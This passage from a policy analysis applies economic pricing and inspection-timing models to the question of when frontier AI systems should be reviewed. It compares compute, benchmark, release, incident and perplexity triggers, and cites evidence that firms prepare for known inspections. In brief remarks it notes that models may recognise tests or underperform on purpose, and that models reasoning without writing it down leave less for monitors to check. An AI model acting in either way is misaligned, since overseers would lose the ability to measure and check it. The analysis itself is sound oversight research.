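A trigger has this advantage only while it keeps the corrections similar in size, and two common features of real reviews make the sizes vary more. The first is that one review often covers many dangers. Alvarez and colleagues describe firms that pay a single menu cost to reprice all their products when the sum of the squared errors reaches a set limit. With n independent products, the kurtosis is 3n/(n + 2), which is 1 for one product, 1.8 for three and 2.5 for ten. Beyond about ten products, such a firm reprices almost as regularly as if it followed a calendar.

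An AI review trigger based on the combined gap across ten unrelated capabilities would likewise give 0.42T, hardly better than the calendar's 0.5T. Regulators could keep the figure at T/6 by giving each dangerous capability its own trigger and reviewing only that capability when it fires, but they would have to hold more reviews. The more capabilities improve together, the smaller the problem, because the combined gap then behaves more like the gap in a single capability.

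Random reviews also weaken a trigger. In another model discussed by Alvarez and colleagues, firms sometimes get a free chance to reprice at a random moment. When 90 per cent of price changes come from these chances and only 10 per cent from reaching the edge of the band, the kurtosis is 3, and a small shock has the same total effect as under Taylor's fixed dates.

### What happens after a large jump

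The kurtosis formula holds only for small shocks. Under a fixed schedule, prices respond no faster to a large shock than to a small one. Under menu costs, a shock larger than the width of the inaction band pushes every firm outside it, so all of them reprice at once and output does not change. Alvarez and colleagues put the minimum size of such a shock at twice the standard deviation of price changes. In the simple model, this is the full width of the band, from −d to d. If some price changes happen at random, the minimum is higher, and it rises without limit as the random share approaches 100 per cent.

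A jump smaller than the width of the band triggers reviews for only some developers. Suppose each developer's review starts when its gap reaches two doublings, and capability doubles every four months, so reviews normally come eight months apart. Suppose also that the developers' gaps are spread evenly between zero and two doublings when capability jumps by one doubling, half the width of the band.

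Half the developers had a gap above one doubling, so they are now past the threshold and start a review at once. The others now have gaps of between one and two doublings, and ordinary growth takes them to the threshold within four months, or two on average. The average wait across all developers is one month, compared with four under an eight-month calendar.

Under the calendar, the jump raises the average gap from one doubling to two. Under the trigger, the average would instead fall to 0.75 doublings if reviewers could finish immediately. Half the developers would have no gap, and the rest would average one and a half doublings. The average would fall because each review removes the old gap along with the new one.

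For a jump that is a fraction j of the band's width, the average wait is (1 − j)²T/2. This is 19 per cent shorter than under the calendar for a jump a tenth as wide as the band, and 75 per cent shorter for a jump half as wide.

These figures depend on developers being spread evenly across gaps, which happens when growth is steady because each developer then spends equal time at every gap. If progress is mainly chance movement around a forecast, the triangular pattern applies instead. Few developers are near the edge in that case, because any that reach it are reviewed and their gap returns to zero. The table gives the share of developers whose review starts immediately after an upward jump.

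| Jump as a share of the band's full width | Even spread | Triangular spread | Evenly staggered calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| 25% | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With a triangular spread, the immediate response grows with the square of the jump for jumps up to half the band. This is why Alvarez and colleagues find that a small shock has almost no immediate effect on prices under either kind of rule.

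A regulator that wants a trigger to catch every developer after a jump must therefore make the band no wider than the jumps it worries about. There is little evidence so far to guide that choice. AISI could not measure the size of the spring 2026 rise in hacking ability, so nobody can say whether the rise exceeded a band of, for example, one and a half doublings.

### Evidence from exchange rates and recent inflation

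Alvarez and colleagues used exchange rates to test the difference between the two families. When a currency falls, imports cost more, and firms have a reason to raise prices. If firms change prices on fixed dates, a fall ten times as large should raise inflation ten times as much in the first month. If menu costs determine when firms change prices, it should raise inflation by more than that.

The study used monthly data from about 70 countries between 1974 and 2014, limited to periods of low inflation. Among countries without fixed exchange rates, a 1 per cent fall in the currency went with about 0.01 percentage points of extra inflation over the following month, and a 10 per cent fall with about 0.2, twenty times as much. After two years the effects were roughly proportional to the size of the fall, which fits the idea that large shocks pass through to prices faster but not more fully.

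The result is fragile because very large currency movements are rare when inflation is low. The sample has only 18 monthly movements above 15 per cent, and the largest by far is a 46 per cent devaluation in South Korea. When Alvarez and colleagues dropped that one observation, the estimated extra effect of large shocks grew somewhat, but its standard error tripled, so the effect was no longer clearly different from zero. The effect also lost significance when they tightened the inflation limit from 8 per cent to 4 or relaxed it to 10.

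The inflation of 2021 to 2023 provided a much better test. For *Large Shocks Travel Fast*, Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara (2023) collected daily online prices of food and drink in six European countries and the United States. On average, a price changed 1.9 times a year before 2022 and 4.3 times a year after the energy shock of 2022. Calvo's model assumes a constant frequency, so it cannot produce such a rise, and neither can a fixed schedule that firms keep to.

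In the model that Cavallo and colleagues fitted to data from real firms, however, the probability of a price change rises gradually as the error grows, rather than jumping at a sharp threshold. They measured an average kurtosis of 2.3, which by the formula gives a small shock an effect of about 0.38T, nearer to Taylor's T/2 than to the simple trigger's T/6. When shocks are small, firms that clearly respond to their own errors may therefore do only modestly better than firms that follow a calendar.

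In *Post-Pandemic Price Flexibility in the U.S.*, Montag and Villar (2025) used the data behind the American consumer price index, which cover far more than food. The typical share of prices that changed in a month rose from about 10 per cent before the pandemic to just above 20 per cent in early 2022. A standard menu-cost model predicted a rise of only a few percentage points, although a similar model had fitted the high inflation of the late 1970s and 1980s well. The model also predicted that price changes would become more alike in size as inflation rose, but they did not. Montag and Villar suggest that repricing had become easier, that the model leaves out important shocks, or both.

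Some firms also seem to have switched rules. CEPR's *Why inflation may respond faster to big shocks* (2026) reports on a large survey of British firms. The share that described their pricing in a way that fits a state-dependent rule rose from 44 per cent in 2019 to an average of 54 per cent since 2023.

Together, these results are strong evidence against a purely time-dependent account of prices after a large shock, and weaker evidence for the simplest menu-cost model. For AI, they support the idea that people will correct a large error early if they can see it and are losing money by it. A regulator may neither see the error nor lose money by it.

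### How AI governance research treats the same choice

No published work appears to apply either family of pricing models to AI oversight, but researchers have compared the timing rules in words. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares time-based and event-based reviews and notes that tying a review to a model's release could delay the release, which companies are likely to resist. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds unannounced spot checks to the comparison and considers event-based assessment most useful when a developer's risks have materially changed, which is the same idea as the selection effect.

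Brundage and colleagues describe something close to an inaction band. They want each certification to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, with clear criteria for when a change requires a new evaluation. The pricing models add a way to calculate how wide that band should be, given the cost of a review and the harm from delay.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) applies an idea from bank regulation to AI. Under the international Basel III rules, regulators can make banks hold more capital during a credit boom. The paper proposes safety requirements that similarly tighten when capability advances quickly and relax when it slows. This rule is also state-dependent, but it sets how strict the requirements are, while the pricing models concern when to review them. It has the same measurement problem, since its index of progress can't by itself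 distinguish a real acceleration in the sector from competitive racing.

### Premises that AI oversight may not meet

The main assumption behind the results for triggers is that somebody observes the gap continuously and at no cost. A shopkeeper knows what this week's delivery cost, but measuring the capability gap is a large part of what an AI review is for. Alvarez and colleagues show that the best rule depends on whether the firm pays to observe the error in its price or to change the price. If only changing the price is costly, the firm should do so when the error leaves a set band, whereas if only observing is costly, it should review the price on dates chosen in advance. If both are costly, the firm should choose its next review date in advance and then change the price only if the error is outside the band.

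The formulas for small shocks also assume that each firm's ideal price moves continuously, so its error reaches the edge of the band without overshooting. AI capability often rises in steps, and one new model can move the gap from the middle of the band to well beyond it. Corrections then vary in size, the kurtosis rises above 1, and the threefold advantage shrinks. Alvarez and colleagues note that not all their results hold as stated when firms face rare, large shocks of their own, although small and large economy-wide shocks still have contrasting effects.

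Every firm in the pricing models can reprice on the same day, but reviewers have limited staff. If a large jump triggers reviews of twelve AI models at once, a single team working at METR's pace starts the last review 11 to 22 weeks after the jump. The average wait is 5.5 to 11 weeks, compared with six months under a yearly calendar.

The bunching can also persist. After the jump, all twelve gaps return to zero at about the same time. In the pricing models, shocks to individual firms soon spread the firms' gaps out again. But if AI developers progress at similar speeds, their gaps may reach the threshold together again.

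A developer that bears only part of the harm from outdated safeguards would choose too wide a band, just as it would choose too long an interval. It would also have a reason not to report crossing a threshold. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accordingly says that the value of event-based review depends on clear triggers and reliable notification by developers.

The engineers' comparison gives equal weight to errors in both directions, but safeguards that are too weak are probably more dangerous than ones that are too strict. Similarly, a price that is too low usually hurts a firm more than one that is too high by the same percentage, because the firm may end up selling at or below cost. Cavallo and colleagues show that a firm should therefore correct low prices sooner than high ones and set each new price slightly above the current ideal. An AI regulator could likewise set a lower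 threshold for unexpected gains than for disappointing progress, and leave some margin in the safeguards after each review.

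## What event triggers fail to detect

An event-triggered review starts late or not at all if capability rises without setting off the trigger. Current rules and proposals rely on five kinds of trigger, and all five can miss large gains in capability.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who has to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs, even before they end | Gains from better methods or after training | The developer, often the only one who knows the figure |
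| Benchmark score | Gains in tested abilities, whatever their cause | Untested abilities and gains above the test's ceiling | Whoever runs the test, often the developer |
| Release | New models offered to customers | Use inside the company and gains after release | The developer, though anyone can see a public release |
| Change to a deployed system | The developer's own upgrades | Tools and methods that outsiders build | The developer, if it finds out |
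| Incident | Dangers that nobody thought to test for | Dangers that have not yet caused harm | The developer, once it is aware |

### Training compute

A compute trigger is useful when a developer plans a training run much larger than its last, because reviewers can prepare before the model exists. It doesn't detect when a developer gets more capability from the same compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

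That figure is the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). (In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers after its initial training on text.) Anthropic's figure also includes this later training, as backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The two counts therefore seem to match, and most of the year's Claude models would not be frontier models under California law, so releasing them would not require a transparency report.

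Anthropic remains covered if it has trained even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who commented under the same post, notes that its largest models may well have exceeded the threshold. He had earlier guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but outsiders can do little to check such figures.

The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower than California's, so a Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties and none of California's duties for frontier models. The EU's count is also broader, because Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

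Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on the post. In California, such a company would not count as a frontier developer, however capable its models were. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. That would help for a while, but Nesov guesses that the new training methods of 2026 alone made compute about three times as productive. If that happened every year, it would cancel out the tenfold reduction in the threshold in about two years.

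California's yearly review of its definitions may correct this failure, since the first report is due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's post. The gap is short only by luck, because if Kaplan had published in February, the next report would have been almost eleven months away, and the Legislature would still have had to act on it.

### Benchmark scores

A trigger based on test scores can catch gains from better methods as well as from more compute, but the score depends on how testers run the test. In its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public setup, so the two companies' scores are not strictly comparable. A regulator would need to standardize the tools, time limit and computing budget before using scores as a trigger.

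The choice of tests matters just as much. A trigger based on task length would have missed much of the rise in hacking ability in spring 2026, and AISI's short hacking tasks had become too easy to measure that rise. Models may also recognise a test or perform below their real ability, so a low score is weaker evidence of what they can do than a high one.

Developers can prepare for public tests, so *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests an index that includes private tests, which outsiders would run on companies' internal models. This would give developers less control over when a score becomes known, but somebody would have to keep writing new private tests as models solved the old ones.

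### Gains without a new model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide non-model gains into three kinds.

An inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs. For example, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini after researchers had it repeatedly combine its own draft answers into better ones. Simple repetition can also help. A model that succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. Fifty attempts may be practical for an attacker who can easily see which one worked.

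A systems gain comes from what people build around the model. Google built Big Sleep by connecting a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It became the first such agent to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

An asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer doesn't have, such as a government's secret list of software flaws. These gains are hard to estimate because the assets are secret. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

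A rule tied to new models doesn't apply in any of these cases, because the model's training compute stays the same and nobody releases a new version. The gain may come from a customer, who usually has no duty to report it, and the developer may not find out. The European Code covers such gains, but only once the developer becomes aware of them. Systems gains also tend to be cheap, and once somebody publishes a method, anyone can copy it.

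One objection is that the base model still limits what tools and extra computing power can achieve. Big Sleep and other demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so a thorough review of each new model might cover most of the danger. Goemans and colleagues accept that such reviews remain necessary but argue that more people can reach dangerous capabilities as widely available models improve. Nine of the paper's eleven writers work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if regulators placed more responsibility on the companies that build systems on its models. Still, the paper's examples support the narrower point that capability can rise after a review.

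A reviewer could leave a margin for such gains only where they are predictable. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for inference gains, because performance tends to rise regularly with the amount of computing used. Forecasting is harder for systems gains and hardest for asset gains. The researchers suggest that developers watch code repositories, research papers and public leaderboards for new methods and re-test deployed models when one appears.

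### Release, and use before release

Release is the easiest trigger to enforce, because customers notice a new product. A review before release means the public never gets an unreviewed model, but the company's own staff may already have spent months using the model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor.

The figures in Kaplan's post, as 机器之心 reports them, show how far ahead internal models can be. The table gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

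| 2026 | Public model | Score | Unreleased internal model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

September's internal model scored higher than November's best public model. The Fable line had gained 9.5 points since June, or about 1.9 a month, so the internal model's lead in November equaled roughly three and a half months of progress at that pace. According to Kaplan, Anthropic already uses the strongest of these models internally. Internal use carries its own risks, and a review triggered by release could come months after those risks begin. The state laws do not require an assessment when a company first uses a model internally.

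The end of training would be an earlier trigger. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. METR needs one or two weeks for an evaluation, so 14 days is just long enough for one but too short for a formal audit that takes several weeks. Lifland and colleagues suggest waiting perhaps nine months after training ends. These waits cover AI research, so staff might still use the model for other work.

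Somebody outside the company also has to know that training has ended. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and says that Anthropic has begun working with them. They could see a model when the staff do. Until such access is common, the developer controls when training ends and what outsiders hear about it.

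### Incidents

An incident can reveal a danger that nobody predicted, so it is a useful backstop for the other triggers. But a dangerous capability may exist for a long time before it causes an incident. If it causes incidents at random, one every ten months on average, there is a 55 per cent chance of none in the first six months and a 30 per cent chance of none in the first year. A year without incidents is therefore weak evidence that safeguards are adequate.

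Other developers may also learn of an incident late. From January 2027, California must publish anonymised, combined figures on critical safety incidents each year, according to the law firm ZwillGen. If the state relied on that publication alone, a competitor with a similar model could learn of a February incident eleven months later and still might not be able to tell that its own model had the same weakness.

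### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen before. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

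log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

Log-perplexity, which researchers also call the pretraining loss, is lower for models that predict better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69 in natural logarithms. Its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

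Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

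In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model stood at 0.732 in November. At the newer rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four, compared with about 17 and 28 months at the old rate. A yearly review that assumed the old rate would therefore come months too late.

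The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI used a small amount of test data, all from its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, it covers a broad range of abilities, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as an ordinary test. Kaplan agrees that it is an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit.

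The main objection is that it ignores reinforcement learning. In the figures that 机器之心 reports, OpenAI's models gained a lot of capability while their perplexity barely changed:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The clearest speed-up in AI progress since 2023 came in that period, with reasoning models, and a trigger based on perplexity alone would probably have missed it.

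Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make perplexity look worse than it is, for instance by changing the last stage of pretraining. A developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't choose models for their perplexity. Making a model score worse on an index of finished abilities would usually mean selling a worse product or lying.

The third objection is that a limit would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because any flaw in the rewards can teach a model bad behaviour. Preliminary evidence comes from one company's models: in an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan concedes that better pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more of their reasoning without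 writing it down, which leaves less for monitors to check. Kaplan expects the monitors to improve as well.

Supporters of limits had already answered some of these objections. Two days before Kaplan's post, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) noted in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki had acknowledged the gap outside pretraining. They regard the gap as a reason to add other limits, not to reject this one, and they think competent auditors who read the training code could catch crude attempts at gaming. But they consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone, which makes Kaplan's main objection more serious.

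Loss is also hard to compare across companies. As Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data.

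Some of these objections matter less if crossing the threshold triggers a review instead of a ban. GPT-4.5 would then have triggered an unnecessary review, which would have taken time and money. The greater problem is that o1 and o3 would not have triggered a review at all. Kaplan proposes keeping perplexity as an early warning and adding an index of finished abilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

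### When looking is expensive

Compute, test scores and perplexity can trigger a review only after someone measures them, and good measurements cost money. In the pricing models, a firm that must pay to check conditions does best to check on dates chosen in advance. In Ricardo Reis's *Inattentive Producers* (2006), the firm chooses the date of each check during the previous one. The date can depend on what the firm learned then, but not on anything that has happened since, so a sudden shock goes undetected until the next scheduled check, as it would under a fixed calendar.

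Fernando Alvarez, Francesco Lippi and Luigi Paciello added a menu cost in *Optimal Price Setting with Observation and Menu Costs* (2011). If the firm in their model finds a pricing error too small to correct but close to the edge of the inaction band, it reviews the price again sooner. This fits surveys in which firms say they review prices more often than they change them.

For AI, the corresponding rule is to run a fairly cheap test on set dates and hold a full review only if the test shows a large enough gap. The best time between tests follows from the same reasoning as the best review interval. Suppose safeguards already allow for steady growth, so that tests are needed only to find unexpected jumps. Let c be the cost of a test, v the number of jumps a month, J their size in doublings and a the monthly harm from each doubling of gap. If each jump is large enough to require a review,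 tests every m months cost c/m a month, and the average delay of m/2 costs avJm/2. The total is lowest at:

m* = √(2c/(avJ))

If capability jumps by one doubling once a year, each doubling causes $1 million of harm a month, and a test costs $500,000 (an invented figure), the best interval between tests is about three and a half months. If a test cost a quarter as much, the interval would halve. A continuous trigger makes sense only if measuring costs almost nothing.

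Tests can also miss a jump. If each test detects it with probability q, independently of the others, the average wait is:

m × (1/q − 1/2)

With quarterly tests, a jump in capability goes undetected for an average of one and a half months if the test never misses, and four and a half months if it misses half the time. The second figure assumes that misses are independent, but often they are not. A test that has reached its ceiling will miss the same jump every quarter until somebody replaces it.

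### How large a change is material

A trigger also needs a rule for how large a change must be to prompt a review. The early company frameworks set numbers for this, but the Code's "material" and California's "substantially modified" have no numerical threshold. Because measurements are noisy, a low threshold causes needless reviews, while a high one leaves real gains unreviewed.

Suppose that errors in the measured gap follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and that somebody tests the model every month.

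| Threshold, in doublings | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance that one test catches a real gain of one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 24% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 16% |

A regulator could require a second test after each alarm, which would prevent many needless reviews but delay necessary ones. More accurate tests would improve the figures in both columns, but each test would cost more.

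Event triggers can also miss a series of small gains if they compare each version only with the previous one. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 scored 4.8 points higher than Fable 5.1. If a review required a five-point rise, neither update would trigger one, although together they added 9.5 points. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full review would catch such cumulative gains.

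Even then, a five-point gain on an index could reflect better essays or the last bit of skill a model needs to finish an attack on a company network. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. The Code avoids this problem by testing whether the developer's case for acceptable risk still holds, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know. But the developer makes that judgement first, often before anyone has tested the changed system, and experts have not agreed on a number that could replace it.

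## How predictable reviews change what developers do

Developers know the review rules and can adapt to them, for example by fixing problems just before a scheduled review or staying just below a threshold that would trigger one. The pricing models leave this out because they treat capability as outside the developer's control, like a shop's rising costs. Economists have modelled how inspection timing affects a company that would rather save effort, and other regulated industries provide evidence of how companies respond.

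### Inspecting for information and inspecting for effort

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a company whose quality is either high or low. For an AI developer, quality could mean how well its safeguards work. From time to time a shock resets quality, and the more effort the company is making when the shock hits, the more likely its new quality is to be high. Outsiders can't see the effort. The company earns according to its reputation, which is the public's estimate of its quality. An inspection costs the regulator money and reveals the true quality to everyone.

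Effort today pays off only if the next inspection finds its effect. The company discounts that reward because it prefers money sooner, at a rate r, and because another shock may wipe out the effect first, at a rate λ. Let T be the time until the next inspection, and k the cost of a unit of effort, measured against the income from a perfect reputation. Full effort is worthwhile if, at every moment:

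average of e^(−(r + λ)T) ≥ k(r + λ)/λ

When inspection dates are fixed, a developer's incentive to comply is weakest just after an inspection and stronger than necessary just before the next. The regulator has to inspect often enough that the incentive is sufficient even at its weakest. If inspections are random and equally likely every day (a constant hazard rate, as in Calvo timing), the incentive stays constant, and the regulator needs fewer inspections.

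A regulator that cares only about effort should therefore inspect at random. A regulator that mainly wants information, for instance to steer pupils away from bad schools, should use fixed dates. Just after an inspection, everybody knows the school's quality, so another visit would reveal little. Uncertainty then grows until a new inspection is worth its cost, and a random visit could easily come before or after that point.

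When both aims matter, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. Each company first gets a period without inspections. When that ends, the regulator inspects some companies immediately and the rest at random times, at a constant rate.

Suppose r is 0.1 a year, λ is 0.9 a year and k is 0.45, all invented figures. All three schedules in the table then sustain full effort. Under the mixed schedule, the regulator inspects 65 per cent of companies when the quiet period ends. The last column uses the earlier formula for the average wait after a capability jump, although the model itself has no jumps.

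| Schedule | Average time between inspections | Average wait after a capability jump |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 8.3 months | 4.2 months |
| Six quiet months, then the mixture | 10.2 months | 9.2 months |
| Random at a constant rate | 12 months | 12 months |

Random visits save the regulator almost a third of its inspections, but they nearly triple the wait after a jump.

Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates are best when inspections are cheap, because the regulator then inspects so often to gather information that the company keeps up its effort anyway. Random visits become more attractive when inspections or the company's effort are expensive. The model leaves out fines, which would probably favour fixed dates.

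### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

*Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) summarises a related model in which the threat of closure replaces reputation. A company runs a project that ends in either a breakthrough, which work makes more likely, or a breakdown, which shirking makes more likely. If an inspection reveals past shirking, the inspector closes the project.

Inspections on fixed dates are best when work mainly produces breakthroughs, as at a start-up. A founder who shirks delays the breakthrough that would end the project, so the project will probably still be running when the inspector arrives, and even a distant inspection deters shirking. Random inspections are best when work mainly prevents breakdowns, as for a guard at a nuclear plant. A distant inspection is a weak threat to a guard, because shirking may cause a breakdown that ends the job first. An inspection therefore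 has to be possible at any moment.

These results assume that inspections always detect past shirking. If evidence of shirking appears only gradually, a second inspection soon after the first adds little, which favours spacing them out. Fixed dates are then best even for some work that prevents breakdowns. But if the risk of breakdown depends strongly on effort, the best policy is again a period without inspections followed by random ones. Random inspections are also favoured if a burst of good work can cover up earlier shirking, because the company could otherwise wait to work hard until just before a known date.

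### Self-reporting between fixed inspections

Both models assume that the regulator will carry out the schedule it announces. Achim and Knoepfle's own model drops this assumption. A regulator that expects a company to comply has little reason to pay for an inspection that will only confirm compliance. The company can't tell when the regulator has skipped an inspection if the dates are random, but it can if they are fixed, and it then concludes that nobody is watching and stops trying. The regulator keeps to a fixed schedule to avoid this.

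In this model, the company knows whether it is complying and reports this to the regulator. While the company reports compliance, the regulator inspects on fixed dates and charges no fines. When the company reports a breach, it pays a fine at once and a running charge until it complies again. Inspections stop during that time. The initial fine is lower if the company reports the breach soon after an inspection, which discourages it from hiding a breach in the hope of fixing it before the next one.

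A regulator that can commit to random visits achieves the same compliance with lower inspection costs. Achim and Knoepfle suggest having one body choose the dates and another inspect, as in German banking supervision. A regulator could also inspect a fixed share of companies and publish the records, though that works less well with a dozen AI developers than with thousands of factories.

The two theories explain the fixed dates of aircraft inspections differently. Varas and colleagues point to the value of the information. An earlier version of the other paper, by Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), adds that the regulator may need to show that it is still vigilant. (Achim then published as Wagner.)

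### Which model fits AI safety work

The argument for random visits is that much safety work, such as guarding model weights, looking for misuse and monitoring AI agents, is meant to prevent breakdowns, and outsiders can hardly see how much effort goes into it. Much of the harm from a lapse would also fall on people other than the developer. A developer could add monitoring staff for a scheduled inspection and move them elsewhere the week after.

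Supporters of fixed dates can reply that reviewers of frontier models mainly lack information. Developers often don't know what a new model can do until they test it, however hard they work on safety. A developer may also care about safety for its own sake. In the model of Varas and colleagues, this has the same effect as making effort easier, so it favours fixed dates. And some safety work is a search for breakthroughs, such as better ways to understand what happens inside an AI model.

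Each side is right about a different kind of review. Capability evaluations mainly provide information, so random dates add little. Checks on whether a developer runs the safeguards it promised are mainly about effort, so unannounced visits suit them better. The argument from research is weaker, because regulators mostly enforce promised safeguards and seldom need to keep a research team working.

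None of the 24 European and state duties compared earlier uses random dates. Yet the yearly audit in Illinois will mainly check whether companies keep their promises, and in the models, surprise is most useful for that kind of check.

### Preparing for a known date

American air pollution provides some of the clearest evidence of preparation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particles in the air only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates before the year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare measuring days with other days. Particulate pollution around these sites was 1.6 per cent lower on measuring days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had recently been clean. There was no gap around sites that measured every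 day. On measuring days, cities were also 10 per cent more likely to issue warnings asking people to pollute less, so local officials may have played a part.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a similar pattern. According to Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), fine-particle pollution rose an average of 9 per cent when sites that measured every third day were off. It also rose 4 per cent when daily monitors were off, and a published calendar can't explain that rise. Oil & Gas Watch quotes the report's caveat that the results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site".

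American nursing homes also seem to prepare for inspections. Physician's Weekly describes a study of payroll records in which staffing rose in the week before the annual inspection, peaked during it and then dropped. According to VUMC News' *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), the older official figures covered only a short period around the inspection. This probably helped make homes look better staffed than they usually were.

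A field experiment in Chile compared predictable and unpredictable inspections. Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September. For *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018) worked with the government to vary inspections across markets and sent undercover shoppers to try to buy the fish. Predictable visits had little effect because vendors hid the hake or claimed to have caught it in August and kept it on ice. Unpredictable visits greatly reduced sales. More frequent visits backfired because vendors learned the inspectors' routine faster. An AI developer that faces the same test every month may likewise learn how to pass it.

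Researchers would need an independent record of what happens between reviews, as Zou had from satellites, to look for such behaviour among AI developers. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) instead simulates a company that reports honestly when it expects an audit and inflates its figures by five percentage points at other times. Auditors who publish their dates find no errors, even if they chose the dates by lottery, but they do find some if they keep the lottery's result private. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that real companies behave this way.

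Preparation can also do lasting good, because a security flaw that a developer fixes before an inspection stays fixed. Varas and colleagues similarly distinguish surprise quizzes, which suit material that students can cram, from scheduled exams, which suit material that takes sustained study.

### Staying below a threshold

Under an event-triggered rule, a developer can avoid a review by staying just below the threshold, sometimes while giving up very little. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model under the three state laws, although its training compute is only 1 per cent below the threshold, or about a seventieth of a doubling.

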